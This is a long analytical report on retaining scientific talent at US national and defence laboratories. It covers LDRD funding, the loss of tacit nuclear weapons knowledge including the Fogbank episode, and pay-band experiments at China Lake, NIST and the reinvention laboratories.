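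In practice laboratories spread the money much more thinly. Los Alamos spent $227 million in fiscal 2025 and supported 439 postdoctoral researchers, along with many students and permanent staff. At that rate, $50 million would support about 97 postdocs, many of them for only part of their time. A GAO audit found a similar pattern among employees generally. In fiscal 2015 LDRD paid for some of the time of 4,556 people at the three weapons laboratories, or 16% of all positions, but for at least half the time of only 1,015, according to Exchange Monitor.

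### The route from temporary to permanent posts

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) cost $1.01 billion in fiscal 2025 and paid for 2,648 projects at all seventeen laboratories. In fiscal 2022 it cost $782.5 million and paid for 2,403 projects, according to the Department of Energy (2024). The average share of laboratory budgets spent on LDRD rose only from 4.19% to 4.25%, so nearly all the growth came from larger budgets. The weapons laboratories spent two thirds of the total.

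Those three laboratories also publish the most detailed figures, in Los Alamos's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*, Lawrence Livermore's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* (2026) and Sandia's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| LDRD in fiscal 2025 | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $227 million | $177 million | $265 million |
| Rate | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
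| Postdoctoral researchers with LDRD support | 439 of 701 (63%) | 205 of about 373 (55%) | 278 of 486 (57%) |
| Those among postdoctoral researchers who became permanent staff | 39 of 65 (60%) | 48 of about 63 (76%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 830 of 2,157 (38%) | 407 of 1,079 (38%) | 418 of 1,252 (33%) |
| Patents | 9 of 31 (29%) | 88 of 147 (60%) | 33 of 86 (38%) |

A postdoctoral appointment is a long trial for both sides, and Los Alamos designs some of its fellowships to lead to a permanent job. For a Director's Postdoctoral Fellow, LDRD pays all costs in the first year, 66% in the second and 33% in any third year, so the fellow has to find work on the laboratory's regular programmes. By the end, the fellow has met potential employers there and done some of the work the laboratory needs. Luis Chacón, who develops algorithms for simulating plasmas, arrived as a Director's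 Fellow in 2000, joined the staff in 2002, began leading LDRD research in 2004 and became a Laboratory Fellow, the laboratory's highest scientific rank, in 2024. The more selective Distinguished Fellowships provide full support for three years, which gives researchers more freedom but less reason to join the laboratory's main work.

LDRD also supports staff after they join. Los Alamos has run a competition offering up to $240,000 a year for two years to people who joined within the previous three years and finished their highest degree within the previous ten. From fiscal 2026 it is merging this competition with the one for exploratory projects, and it aims to have early-career staff lead 10–20% of the projects it funds.

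Whether LDRD helps postdoctoral researchers get permanent jobs is less clear. At Livermore, researchers with LDRD support made up 55% of postdoctoral researchers from 2021 to 2025 but about 74% of those who joined the staff. At Los Alamos, they made up 61% of postdoctoral researchers but 54% of those who joined. The two laboratories have similar missions and spend at similar rates, so the money alone doesn't explain the difference. Livermore may give LDRD money to people it already hopes to hire, or its projects may prepare researchers better for its other work.

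LDRD can bring promising people to a laboratory, but keeping them also depends on whether the regular programmes can employ them. Sandia increased the number of postdoctoral researchers with LDRD support from 209 in 2022 to 278 in 2025, but the total number of postdocs it moved to permanent posts, with or without that support, fell from 94 to 36. Los Alamos also supported more postdocs through LDRD, but the total it moved to permanent posts fell from 120 to 65.

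### What the counts cannot show

LDRD adds less than 6% to a laboratory's costs and supports a third or more of its publications. It would be fairer to compare LDRD with the laboratory's other research programmes than with its total costs, because a weapons laboratory's costs include plutonium facilities, security and classified engineering, which produce few journal articles. The laboratories also count postdoctoral researchers as supported by LDRD if they charge just 10% of their time to it. Los Alamos and Sandia count a publication if they judge that it would not exist without LDRD, although its authors might have written something equally good with different money.

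The evidence on retention is weaker still. Of the 64 scientists whom Los Alamos named as Fellows from 2016 to 2025, 59 had worked on an LDRD project, on average about 15 years earlier. But Fellows are people who stayed, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the scientists who left had also worked on one. Good scientists win more LDRD competitions and get more offers from elsewhere, so a simple comparison of turnover could show no benefit even if the programme helps to retain people. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost, and count how many in each group were still at the laboratory five or ten years later. The laboratories already rank proposals, so they should have most of the data.

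The remaining evidence is mostly the opinion of people close to the programme. In 2004, managers at the four laboratories that mainly did nuclear weapons and environmental work told GAO that LDRD was vital for recruiting and keeping top scientists. Managers at five Office of Science laboratories called it important but less vital. The difference is plausible, because ordinary projects at science laboratories already let people do open research and publish it. Ambrose (2017), in *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review*, reported that a department advisory panel also concluded that LDRD was important for recruitment and retention.

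Audits have found fewer problems with how laboratories choose projects than with how they report results. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) found that every project reviewed at five laboratories met the department's selection guidelines, but GAO thought better performance reporting could help oversight. The weapons laboratories agreed on a common set of long-term indicators in fiscal 2020, but most count awards and honours, so they still don't measure which staff leave.

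### The argument that LDRD is a tax

Members of the House Appropriations Committee have made the main case against LDRD. They accepted in 2003 that discretionary research was "crucial to attracting and retaining scientific talent", but objected to how the department paid for it. Congress votes money for particular programmes, and each laboratory then takes a percentage of that money for research that Congress didn't choose. In 2000 the committee complained that this protected LDRD "at the expense of all other programs in the Department". It wanted LDRD to have its own line in the budget, so that it would have to compete with other programmes for money.

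The committee had two further objections in 2003. Congress sets separate limits on defence and civilian spending, but laboratory directors could pool money from both. Other agencies that were customers of the laboratories had to sign a statement that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with the laws that funded them. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of these agencies could reliably certify this, and that most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

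GAO replied the following year, mainly with legal arguments. The law requires the department to recover its full costs when it works for another agency, and LDRD is one of those costs. GAO compared the department to a private supplier, which also includes its general expenses in its prices. Senior officials at six agencies told GAO that the charge did not limit their ability to comply with the law.

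The comparison answers the legal question better than the political one. An agency that dislikes a private supplier's price can usually find another supplier, but it can't easily replace a weapons laboratory. The sums are also substantial. At Sandia's rate, the Defense Department paid roughly $71 million for LDRD in fiscal 2025 on $1.29 billion of other work.

The department's practical reply is that sponsors get their money's worth. Each laboratory reviews its projects every year, and together they reported that defence, civilian and homeland security sponsors each benefited from at least as much LDRD as they had paid for. This test is easy to pass, because one project can count towards all three groups. The stronger argument is that sponsors benefit from being able to call on good scientists already at the laboratory, whom no single programme has much reason to pay to keep. This argument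 depends on LDRD keeping those scientists there.

Congress lowered the ceiling from 6% to 4% for only one year. The House committee put spending that year at about $200 million, compared with the $300 million that the department expected to spend in fiscal 2001. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many scientists left or turned down jobs because of the cut. Even good figures might have missed the effect of a lasting reduction, since a one-year cut probably wouldn't have driven many people out.

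A separate budget line would have let Congress see and debate the amount. It would also have made the money less predictable, which matters to a scientist deciding whether to spend three years on a risky project. Congress has instead moved towards protecting LDRD at the weapons laboratories, where the department has had to provide at least 5% since fiscal 2016.

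## How weapons laboratories lose knowledge

When an experienced scientist leaves a weapons laboratory, the laboratory keeps the scientist's reports, drawings and computer programs but loses whatever the scientist never wrote down. Some of that is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't write instructions that would enable a child to ride, so they show the child what to do and let the child practise. Such a skill lasts only while people practise it and teach it to others.

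In 1995 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). If they are right, a state that stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, would have to reinvent them even if it still had all the documents. Some people who study disarmament find this prospect appealing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The same erosion is a danger for a laboratory that has to keep old weapons working.

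### What the designers said

Mostly between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos and Livermore. By then designers relied on "codes", computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulate an explosion from known physics. The designers all regarded the codes as approximations, and one said that they accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

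The hardest part to simulate was boosting. A modern weapon has two stages, and the first is a small atomic bomb that fusion gas makes much more powerful. The gas starts to react only after the bomb has begun to explode, so laboratory experiments can't easily reproduce the process. If boosting falls short, the first stage may fail to ignite the second, and the weapon would then produce a small fraction of its intended explosion.

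Designers adjusted the codes until they matched the results of real nuclear tests. Even then, they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured energy. They also judged which parts of a code to trust and which departures from the design mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 reports a month, for each type of weapon, of parts with nicks, scratches and similar defects. They had to decide which parts were still good enough to use.

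One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working beside older ones. They needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. They had few people to learn from. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the whole country, and another counted about seventy.

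Nuclear tests also exposed mistakes by the designers who trained others. A designer could argue about why a test had failed, but usually not about whether it had. The United States lost that check when it stopped testing for three years from 1958. Interviewees remembered that people trusted the computer codes more and more, especially as senior staff left. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, one of the fusion gases, affected ageing weapons. The laboratories had probably not lost much skill in three years, but they had become seriously overconfident.

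One weakness of the interviews is that many designers opposed a permanent test ban, so they had a motive to say that nobody could do their job without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge, as did computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer codes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how much skill a laboratory needs, because most of the interviewees had worked on compact, highly optimised weapons, in which small changes can cause failure. Older and heavier designs tolerate more mistakes.

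### Whether rediscovery is easier than discovery

MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why recreating a tacit skill should be easier than creating it. But people who know a thing is possible, and roughly how others did it, might still be able to do it more quickly, so the two checked their claim against the history of countries that built atomic bombs after the United States.

| Country | Start of the main effort | First atomic test | Help from an earlier programme |
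|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of an American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with the design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded design papers |

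The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the same American bomb, but both took longer than the Americans had and had to redo much of the original work. The British knew the bomb's principles and list of components very well, but their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't attack.

The comparison is imperfect because these countries had fewer resources and also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium. Livermore is a better comparison. When it opened in 1952, it had formal access to Los Alamos's data and could use the national stock of nuclear material. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

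Other evidence supports the objection. The later countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and three of the four went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that knowing a bomb is feasible saves a great deal of effort. The Soviet team, for example, could pursue fewer approaches at once. They also accept that engineers can bring relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and that a crude weapon might need much less skill than a sophisticated one.

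A country that once built nuclear weapons could probably build some kind of weapon again more easily than it did the first time. But the American laboratories have to replace parts in particular warheads and vouch, without a nuclear test, that the result will work as the original did. Having done it before helps much less with this task, as the United States discovered when it tried to make one of its own materials again.

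### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant made it in the 1980s. The production facilities closed in the 1990s, and the government later dismantled all of them except a pilot plant that had made small quantities for tests.

In 2000 NNSA began a programme to extend the W76's life, which required new Fogbank. It saw immediately that this would be difficult to make. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. An earlier project to refurbish another warhead, the W87, had cost over $300 million more than planned and run about two years late. In its own review of that project, NNSA had warned its staff not to assume they could make something again just because they had made it once.

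NNSA sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an easier substitute in case both failed.

NNSA then managed the new plant, the pilot plant and the substitute material badly. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in 30 years, and its schedule left no room for delay. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA imposed stricter ones. The manager of the W76 programme couldn't settle the dispute because the construction project belonged to a different office. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA had also stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other warheads. When work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality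 of the material. NNSA turned to the substitute only late in the process.

The first attempts at full production did not yield usable Fogbank. NNSA spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy organisation.

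*Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, summarizes a 2009 article from Los Alamos's weapons journal that traced the problem to a missing impurity that Fogbank needed. The impurity had been present in an ingredient used in the 1980s, but modern purification removed it. Fogbank's original makers hadn't known that it mattered.

This makes Fogbank a stranger case than the ones MacKenzie and Spinardi described. A specification lists the ingredients and steps its writers think are important, and nobody had reason to list this one. Better record-keeping would probably not have helped, and retired workers could not have explained something they had never known. The old process worked because the plant kept using the same inputs in the same way. If production had continued, a change in purification might still have spoiled a batch, but experienced staff could have compared it with the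 previous one.

NNSA lost the ability to make Fogbank within about a decade of closing the plant, faster than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested for the loss of weapons design knowledge.

People disagreed about how much this mattered. Some used Fogbank to argue that the laboratories couldn't refurbish old warheads forever and should design new ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposed the new designs, replied that NNSA had only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejected a newspaper's claim that the delays showed a wider technical decline. NNSA said in August 2009 that Fogbank was not then delaying deliveries to the Navy.

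NNSA needed years to recover Fogbank, a warhead material, even though it knew in advance that the skill was gone and had a plan and a surviving pilot plant. GAO attributed much of the delay to poor management, and the critics are right that the $69 million spent on Fogbank was small, about 3% of the $2.1 billion that NNSA estimated it spent on extending warheads' lives from fiscal 2003 to 2008. But NNSA would have been in more trouble if it had discovered several such losses at once.

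NNSA avoided a similar problem with the B61 bomb mainly through luck. It no longer made a plastic that the bomb needed, and it spent $11 million on a substitute that didn't work. Then the military dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic, and NNSA took the plastic it needed from other B61s that it was dismantling.

### The Chiles Commission and the ageing workforce

Before NNSA started on the W76, Congress had commissioned a study of weapons skills. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) is usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, the retired admiral H. G. Chiles. Its members visited all eight sites in the weapons complex, held about 75 group discussions with more than 1,000 staff, and received 5,733 replies to a survey of 10,700 people.

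The sites had cut their total workforce by about 23% since 1993 by hiring very few people and paying older ones to retire early. This avoided many compulsory layoffs, but it left fewer experienced staff to teach and fewer new staff to learn from them. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. Y-12, where Fogbank was made, hired 60 people into its weapons programme and lost over 1,200.

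More than 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of American scientists and engineers. The commission expected yearly losses to retirement to be 60% to 150% higher than in the rest of the economy. Among nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60% were between 50 and 65. Since a new designer needed to work with a senior one for at least five years, the laboratories had to start hiring almost immediately.

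Recruitment was also difficult, because the laboratories had hired so little that engineering and computing students often no longer knew about them. New staff waiting for security clearances sometimes spent long periods on unrelated work. Staff worried that the government might lose interest in nuclear weapons or close their site, and in the survey they consistently placed job security among the three things they valued most. The commission nevertheless said the programme was "not in crisis" and found current staff talented and dedicated.

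Early follow-ups were mixed. Congress's Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate it had found "deep morale and personnel problems". In February 2005, GAO reported that about 37% of workers with critical skills were at or near retirement age, although it thought the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep such workers were generally effective. Comparing that figure with the commission's 34% can't show whether the workforce had aged, because GAO's figure covers a narrower group and counts workers at or near retirement age rather than those over 50. GAO also listed possible changes of contractor among the threats to retention, shortly before both Los Alamos and Livermore changed contractors.

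Recent figures, such as those on turnover at Los Alamos, mostly cover departures rather than ages. GAO was still asking NNSA for a full analysis of its workforce needs in 2026, so there may be no up-to-date equivalent of the commission's figures. But a designer who joined at 27 and had five years' experience when the United States last tested a nuclear weapon, in 1992, would be 66 in 2026. Nearly all the senior designers the commission worried about must therefore have retired, and the laboratories now depend on people whom that generation trained.

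### Replacing tests with simulation and experiment

The government's main response to the end of nuclear testing is stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain existing weapons through non-nuclear experiments, inspection and computer simulation. In 1999 the government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it for ten years. The laboratories got some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Livermore and Los Alamos could continue underground plutonium experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

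The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the programme has helped the laboratories understand the physics better and recruit and train a new generation. Interesting science and fast computers attract people who might not want to spend a career inspecting old weapons. But senior managers at both laboratories told its author that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on scientists' expert judgement. Simulation has not removed the need for the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi feared would be lost.

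Without nuclear testing, it is harder to tell which weapon designers are skilled. A successful explosion used to be the main proof that a designer had learned the job, and the Chiles Commission observed that nothing had taken its place. When 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos discussed the laboratory's future in 1993, one predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on little or no data. Los Alamos and Livermore can partly make up for the loss of testing by checking each other's work. The commission considered this essential, but found that the two laboratories, long-standing rivals, still had trouble sharing information. Independent review can catch an individual's mistakes, but it is less likely to catch an error that both laboratories' computer codes share.

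### Teaching and archives

New weapons designers traditionally learn by working beside experienced ones, and nobody seems to have found a better way. The commission worried that too few experienced people would have time to teach once hiring picked up. Los Alamos had started a course in weapons design in October 1996, and Sandia a two-year course in October 1998 with 12 people. Neither laboratory had a way to measure its course's success. The commission also wanted the laboratories to use more retired staff as teachers and reviewers. It proposed a small reserve of former weapons workers, like the military reserves, whom the government could recall if needed.

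The British bomb programme suggests that teaching has limits. Its Los Alamos veterans could pass on only what they had done themselves, and together they had not done every job. A laboratory that pairs each senior designer with a junior one can still lose a technician's skills if nobody thinks to give the technician a trainee.

Archives are cheaper and can preserve more. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes a classified library where staff in six specialised facilities digitise material from the whole history of the nuclear programme. Such an archive is most useful for test data, because designers don't use a new code until it reproduces the results of past tests. Even designers who never saw a test therefore check their work against old measurements. Archives are much less reliable for manufacturing. The records of Fogbank were poor, but even complete ones would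 have omitted the impurity, because the original makers didn't know it mattered.

### Real weapons work

The remaining remedy is to give people warheads to design and parts to make. Experience in designing whole weapons had become rare by 2005, when Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus". Most of them could have retired the next day, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*.

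Current programmes provide some of that practice. The W80-4, for a new air-launched cruise missile, is a $13 billion refurbishment of an existing warhead. NNSA expects to finish it in September 2033, a year later than planned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. Refurbishment gives engineers experience of fitting a warhead to a new missile, replacing parts and meeting military requirements. It gives designers less practice in making the basic choices about a nuclear explosive, and they still don't get the proof that a nuclear test used to provide. In 2019 NNSA also set up an office to develop new technologies before a warhead programme needs them. It had planned similar early work on a substitute for Fogbank but did it too late.

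Plutonium production shows how long a restart can take. A pit is the plutonium core of a weapon's first stage. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 a year until 1989, and over roughly the next 25 years the United States made only 29 for its weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production*. Congress then told NNSA to reach a rate of 80 a year in 2027. In 2020 GAO recommended a single master schedule for all the work this involved. In December 2025 NNSA still had neither that schedule nor a full cost estimate that met GAO's standards, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

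Pit production depends on floor space and on how much plutonium a building may safely hold, as well as on skill, and safety failures shut the plutonium facility at Los Alamos for years. But restarting production is the only one of these remedies that would reveal a missing step like the one in Fogbank production, because staff would have to make the pits and check them against the specification.

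## Pay experiments at US defence laboratories

Unlike the Department of Energy, the Pentagon staffs most of its laboratories with civil servants. Since 1980 some of these laboratories have kept their civil servants but changed the rules on their pay.

### The Navy's experiment at China Lake

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 lets the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) suspend parts of federal personnel law to test alternatives. An experiment can change the rules on hiring, job grading, pay and layoffs, but not those on leave, benefits, equal opportunity, political activity or merit principles, according to OPM's *A Status Report on Personnel Demonstration Projects in the Federal Government* (2006). The act limits each experiment to five years and 5,000 people, and OPM can supervise only ten at a time.

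In 1980 the Navy started the first experiment by changing the pay rules at two California laboratories, in China Lake and San Diego. Both were struggling to recruit good scientists and engineers and to keep the best of them. Congress later lifted the limit on staff numbers, extended the experiment twice and made it permanent in 1994.

Under the General Schedule, personnel specialists set a job's grade by comparing a written description of the job with official standards. The top step of a grade pays only about 30% more than the bottom step. A manager who wanted to pay a good engineer much more had to get the engineer promoted, which usually meant showing that the job itself had become harder.

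The Navy replaced the grades with pay bands. It sorted the laboratories' white-collar jobs into five career paths, including those for scientists and engineers, technicians, and clerical staff, and divided each path into four to six bands. Each band covered at least two of the old grades. The highest salary in the first band for scientists was nearly 80% above the lowest, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Recruitment, Retention, and Utilization of Federal Scientists and Engineers* (1993). If that band had started at $50,000, a manager could have hired someone at $65,000 and later raised the salary to almost $90,000 without a promotion.

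The Navy also changed how staff earned raises. On the General Schedule, staff with an acceptable rating gain a step, worth about 3%, every one to three years. More than 90% of federal employees got such a rating, so their pay depended almost entirely on length of service. The Navy pooled the money for these steps and for promotions within a band, and divided it according to points from yearly appraisals. Staff with poor ratings could also lose some or all of the annual raise that other federal employees received automatically.

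In 2002, China Lake gave 11.3% of its staff the highest of five ratings, and their salaries rose by an average of 5.3% on top of the general increase, according to GAO's *Human Capital* (2004). The average raise was 3.4% for the next rating and 1.8% for the middle one. Only six people received either of the two lowest ratings. A scientist who got the top average every year for ten years would earn about 40% more than a colleague who started on the same salary and always got the middle average. OPM reported the same gap between high and average performers after ten years, according to FEDweek's *Performance Pay Provides Rewards, OPM Says*.

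Only 29% of staff favoured the project in 1979, just before it started. Support passed 50% in 1984 and reached 71% in 1998, according to Government Executive's *Coming Together* (2003).

### What the comparison found

OPM compared the two laboratories with similar Navy laboratories at White Oak in Maryland, Dahlgren in Virginia and Warminster in Pennsylvania, which had stayed on the General Schedule. The experimental laboratories paid starting salaries 20–30% higher for comparable jobs. Their new scientists then got smaller raises than General Schedule staff for the first five years, which recovered some of the cost. Turnover among highly rated staff was consistently about half that at the comparison laboratories. OPM also found that more low performers left.

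The surveys of managers were less favourable. In 1981, 47% of managers at the experimental laboratories thought they could attract high-quality candidates. The share rose to 60% in 1987 and was back at 47% in 1989. At the comparison laboratories, the share fell from around 50% to 30% over the same period. The new rules seem to have protected the Navy's two laboratories from a worsening hiring market, but they didn't make recruitment easier than at the start.

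Estimates of the cost vary:

| Who made the estimate | Effect on salary costs |
|---|---|
| GAO, 1988 | About 1% more each year |
| Congressional Budget Office, 1991, from OPM's preliminary figures | About 6% more after 11 years |
| OPM, cited by the National Research Council, 1993 | 2.35% more overall |
| OPM, looking back on the first ten years | Average salaries 2–3% above the comparison sites |

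Even the highest of these is small compared with the gap between federal and private salaries, which official estimates put at 25–30% around 1990. The laboratories also saved about 0.8% of payroll because supervisors and personnel staff spent less time grading jobs.

GAO's *Federal Personnel* (1988) found too little data to support OPM's conclusion that the experiment had improved recruitment, retention and the laboratories' effectiveness, though it accepted that staff were generally satisfied and that line managers could make sound personnel decisions. GAO told OPM to evaluate later projects more carefully. Musell's *Changing the Classification of Federal White-Collar Jobs* (1991), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, pointed out that OPM had no turnover figures from before the experiment and had never measured productivity.

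The lack of turnover figures from before 1980 is a serious problem. If the two Californian laboratories were already losing fewer good people than the eastern ones, the later gap might have had little to do with pay. Turnover also fell at all the laboratories after 1987, and it fell faster at the comparison sites. Ratings may not have been comparable across laboratories, because supervisors at the experimental ones knew that a rating would decide someone's raise.

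The result for starting salaries is much more certain, because the new rules let managers set them and managers did. An effect on retention is plausible, since people who expect larger raises have more reason to stay, but its size is unknown. OPM warned in *Demonstration Projects and Alternative Personnel Systems* that it could not separate the effects of individual changes, because each project introduced several at once.

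### The reinvention laboratories

Congress expanded these experiments without waiting for better evidence. The defence law for fiscal 1995 let the Pentagon run projects "generally similar in nature" to China Lake's at its Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories, a group of military research centres. The law set no end date and no limit on the number of staff or projects. Since October 2000 the defence secretary has been able to approve such projects without going through the Office of Personnel Management.

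The Air Force Research Laboratory was the first defence laboratory to start a pay experiment, in 1997. By 2006 there were eight such projects covering 25,555 people, nearly half of them at the Navy's warfare centres. Each laboratory designed its own project. The Air Force scored its scientists each year on six factors that it considered important in a research laboratory, and plotted each person's score against their salary. People whose contribution was high for their salary got larger raises. The Naval Research Laboratory used a similar method, and the share of its staff whose pay matched their contribution rose from about 68% in 1999 to about 81% in 2002. Because the laboratory judged contribution itself, the rise shows that it applied its formula but doesn't show that the formula was right.

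The projects affected salaries very differently. GAO collected figures on the growth of average salaries from the year before each project started:

| Project | Years since start | Growth in average salary | Growth in comparison group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake | 5 | 31.6% | 27.7% | +3.9 |
| NIST | 5 | 31.1% | 21.9% | +9.2 |
| Naval Research Laboratory | 3 | 10.4% | 13.6% | −3.2 |
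| Navy warfare centre, Dahlgren | 4 | 13.6% | 19.1% | −5.5 |
| Navy warfare centre, Newport | 3 | 11.0% | 13.6% | −2.6 |

Pay bands don't raise the payroll by themselves, because managers decide how much money goes into the pool for raises. The laboratories had a reason to be careful, since they all earn part of their income by charging customers. But a laboratory that spends no more on pay than before can reward its best scientists only by giving others less. GAO also cautioned that average salaries don't show whether total salary costs were higher or lower, and an average can fall because young staff have replaced older ones.

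The experiments seemed to help recruitment modestly. An evaluation in 2002 found that starting salaries for scientists and engineers were highest at the laboratories that had joined earliest. Managers in the programme were more satisfied with the competence of new recruits. The share of scientists and engineers with advanced degrees rose slightly at participating laboratories and fell slightly at those that had not yet joined. At the earliest laboratories to join, the share of staff who thought that pay depended on how well people did their jobs rose from 26% in 1996, before the change, to 65% in 2004. However, they did not rate the fairness of pay administration significantly higher than staff on the General Schedule did.

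### NIST's own system

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, adopted a similar system by a different route. In the early 1980s a panel led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy defence secretary, studied the federal laboratories and recommended a separate personnel system for their scientists. The proposal stalled as a government-wide measure, so its supporters used a spending bill to try it at NIST alone, and a House committee made it an experiment, according to Government Executive's *Noble Experiments* (1996).

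NIST had long struggled to recruit scientists and engineers because of salary limits. Turnover among its research staff was low, however, at 4.7% in 1987, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (1988). NIST's pay experiment started in January 1988 with about 3,000 people and four career paths, each with five pay bands.

The original plan was to raise all salaries until pay and benefits matched the private sector's. NIST found that the gap varied so much between occupations and sites that a general raise would overpay some people while still underpaying others, so it used higher starting salaries, performance raises and bonuses instead. After eight years, average salaries were about 10% above comparable General Schedule ones, a deliberate choice by NIST's management.

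In the first three years, neither turnover nor the quality of recruits, by measures such as university grades, changed significantly. Turnover was already low and recruits were already good, so there was little room for improvement. People who left mentioned salary less often as a reason. A later evaluation found that NIST kept more of its high performers than the comparison group did. Congress made the system permanent in 1996.

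The Commerce Department extended NIST's model to some of its other offices in 1998, and that project has the clearest figures on who leaves. In its seventh year, 2.2% of the 1,392 people who scored 90 or more in their appraisals left, compared with 5.3% of those who scored 70–79, 13.3% of those who scored 60–69, and five of the ten people who scored below 50. Performance pay should produce this pattern, but very few people had the lowest scores, and some people may have scored badly because they had already lost interest in the job.

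Performance pay depends on supervisors being willing to give low scores, and few were. In 2002, nearly 78% of NIST's staff scored 80 or more out of 100, and three people were rated unsatisfactory. At the Commerce Department's other offices, ten people who scored 60–69 received an average bonus of $925, while people who scored 70–79 received an average of $742. GAO thought this could have happened because each group of managers set its own bonuses and nobody compared them across groups.

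### Hiring, term appointments and pay above the ceiling

The pay bands let laboratories offer higher salaries, but the laboratories needed separate exemptions to shorten the hiring procedure. NIST received wider authority to hire directly and examine candidates itself, and used it to fill 95% of its science and engineering vacancies in the first three years. This cut the average time to fill a post by several weeks. The defence laboratories sorted candidates into broad quality groups instead of choosing from the top three, and several could use a simplified procedure to appoint graduates with strong grades. Congress has since given the defence laboratories direct-hire authority, including for candidates with advanced degrees.

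Some of this advantage was temporary. When the experiments worked, Congress gave similar recruitment tools to the whole government. Commerce's evaluators found that the quality of new recruits had improved in the offices in its experiment, but also in the comparison group, possibly because that group had similar tools by then.

Term appointments let a laboratory hire for a project without promising a career. According to OPM's *Demonstration Project Features by Project*, several of the reinvention laboratories could make these appointments for up to six years, and could convert people to permanent posts if the original competition had been open. This is much more useful for research than the British limit of two years, beyond which departments need special approval. The laboratories could also give scientists sabbaticals after seven years of federal service, and offer retired staff unpaid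 posts with office space. These unpaid posts are an inexpensive way to keep experience that weapons laboratories struggle to replace.

Very few posts pay above grade 15. A law from just after the Second World War lets agencies pay some researchers more without making them managers. In 1991, about 250 scientists and professionals in research and development were paid this way. Some reinvention laboratories added a band above grade 15 for "senior scientific technical managers", who lead research and also supervise people. Around 2000 the Pentagon reserved 40 of these posts for all its laboratories, whose pay experiments then covered nearly 24,000 staff. Forty posts are enough to keep a few famous scientists, but they do nothing for the people just below them.

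### The National Security Personnel System

In November 2003 Congress let the Pentagon build a much larger version, the National Security Personnel System (NSPS). It had pay bands, performance pay, faster hiring and simpler job grading, and OPM considered it a further development of the laboratory experiments. The Pentagon moved its first staff into the system in 2006, and by 2009 it covered more than 200,000 people. Congress repealed it that October and gave the Pentagon until the start of 2012 to move everyone out.

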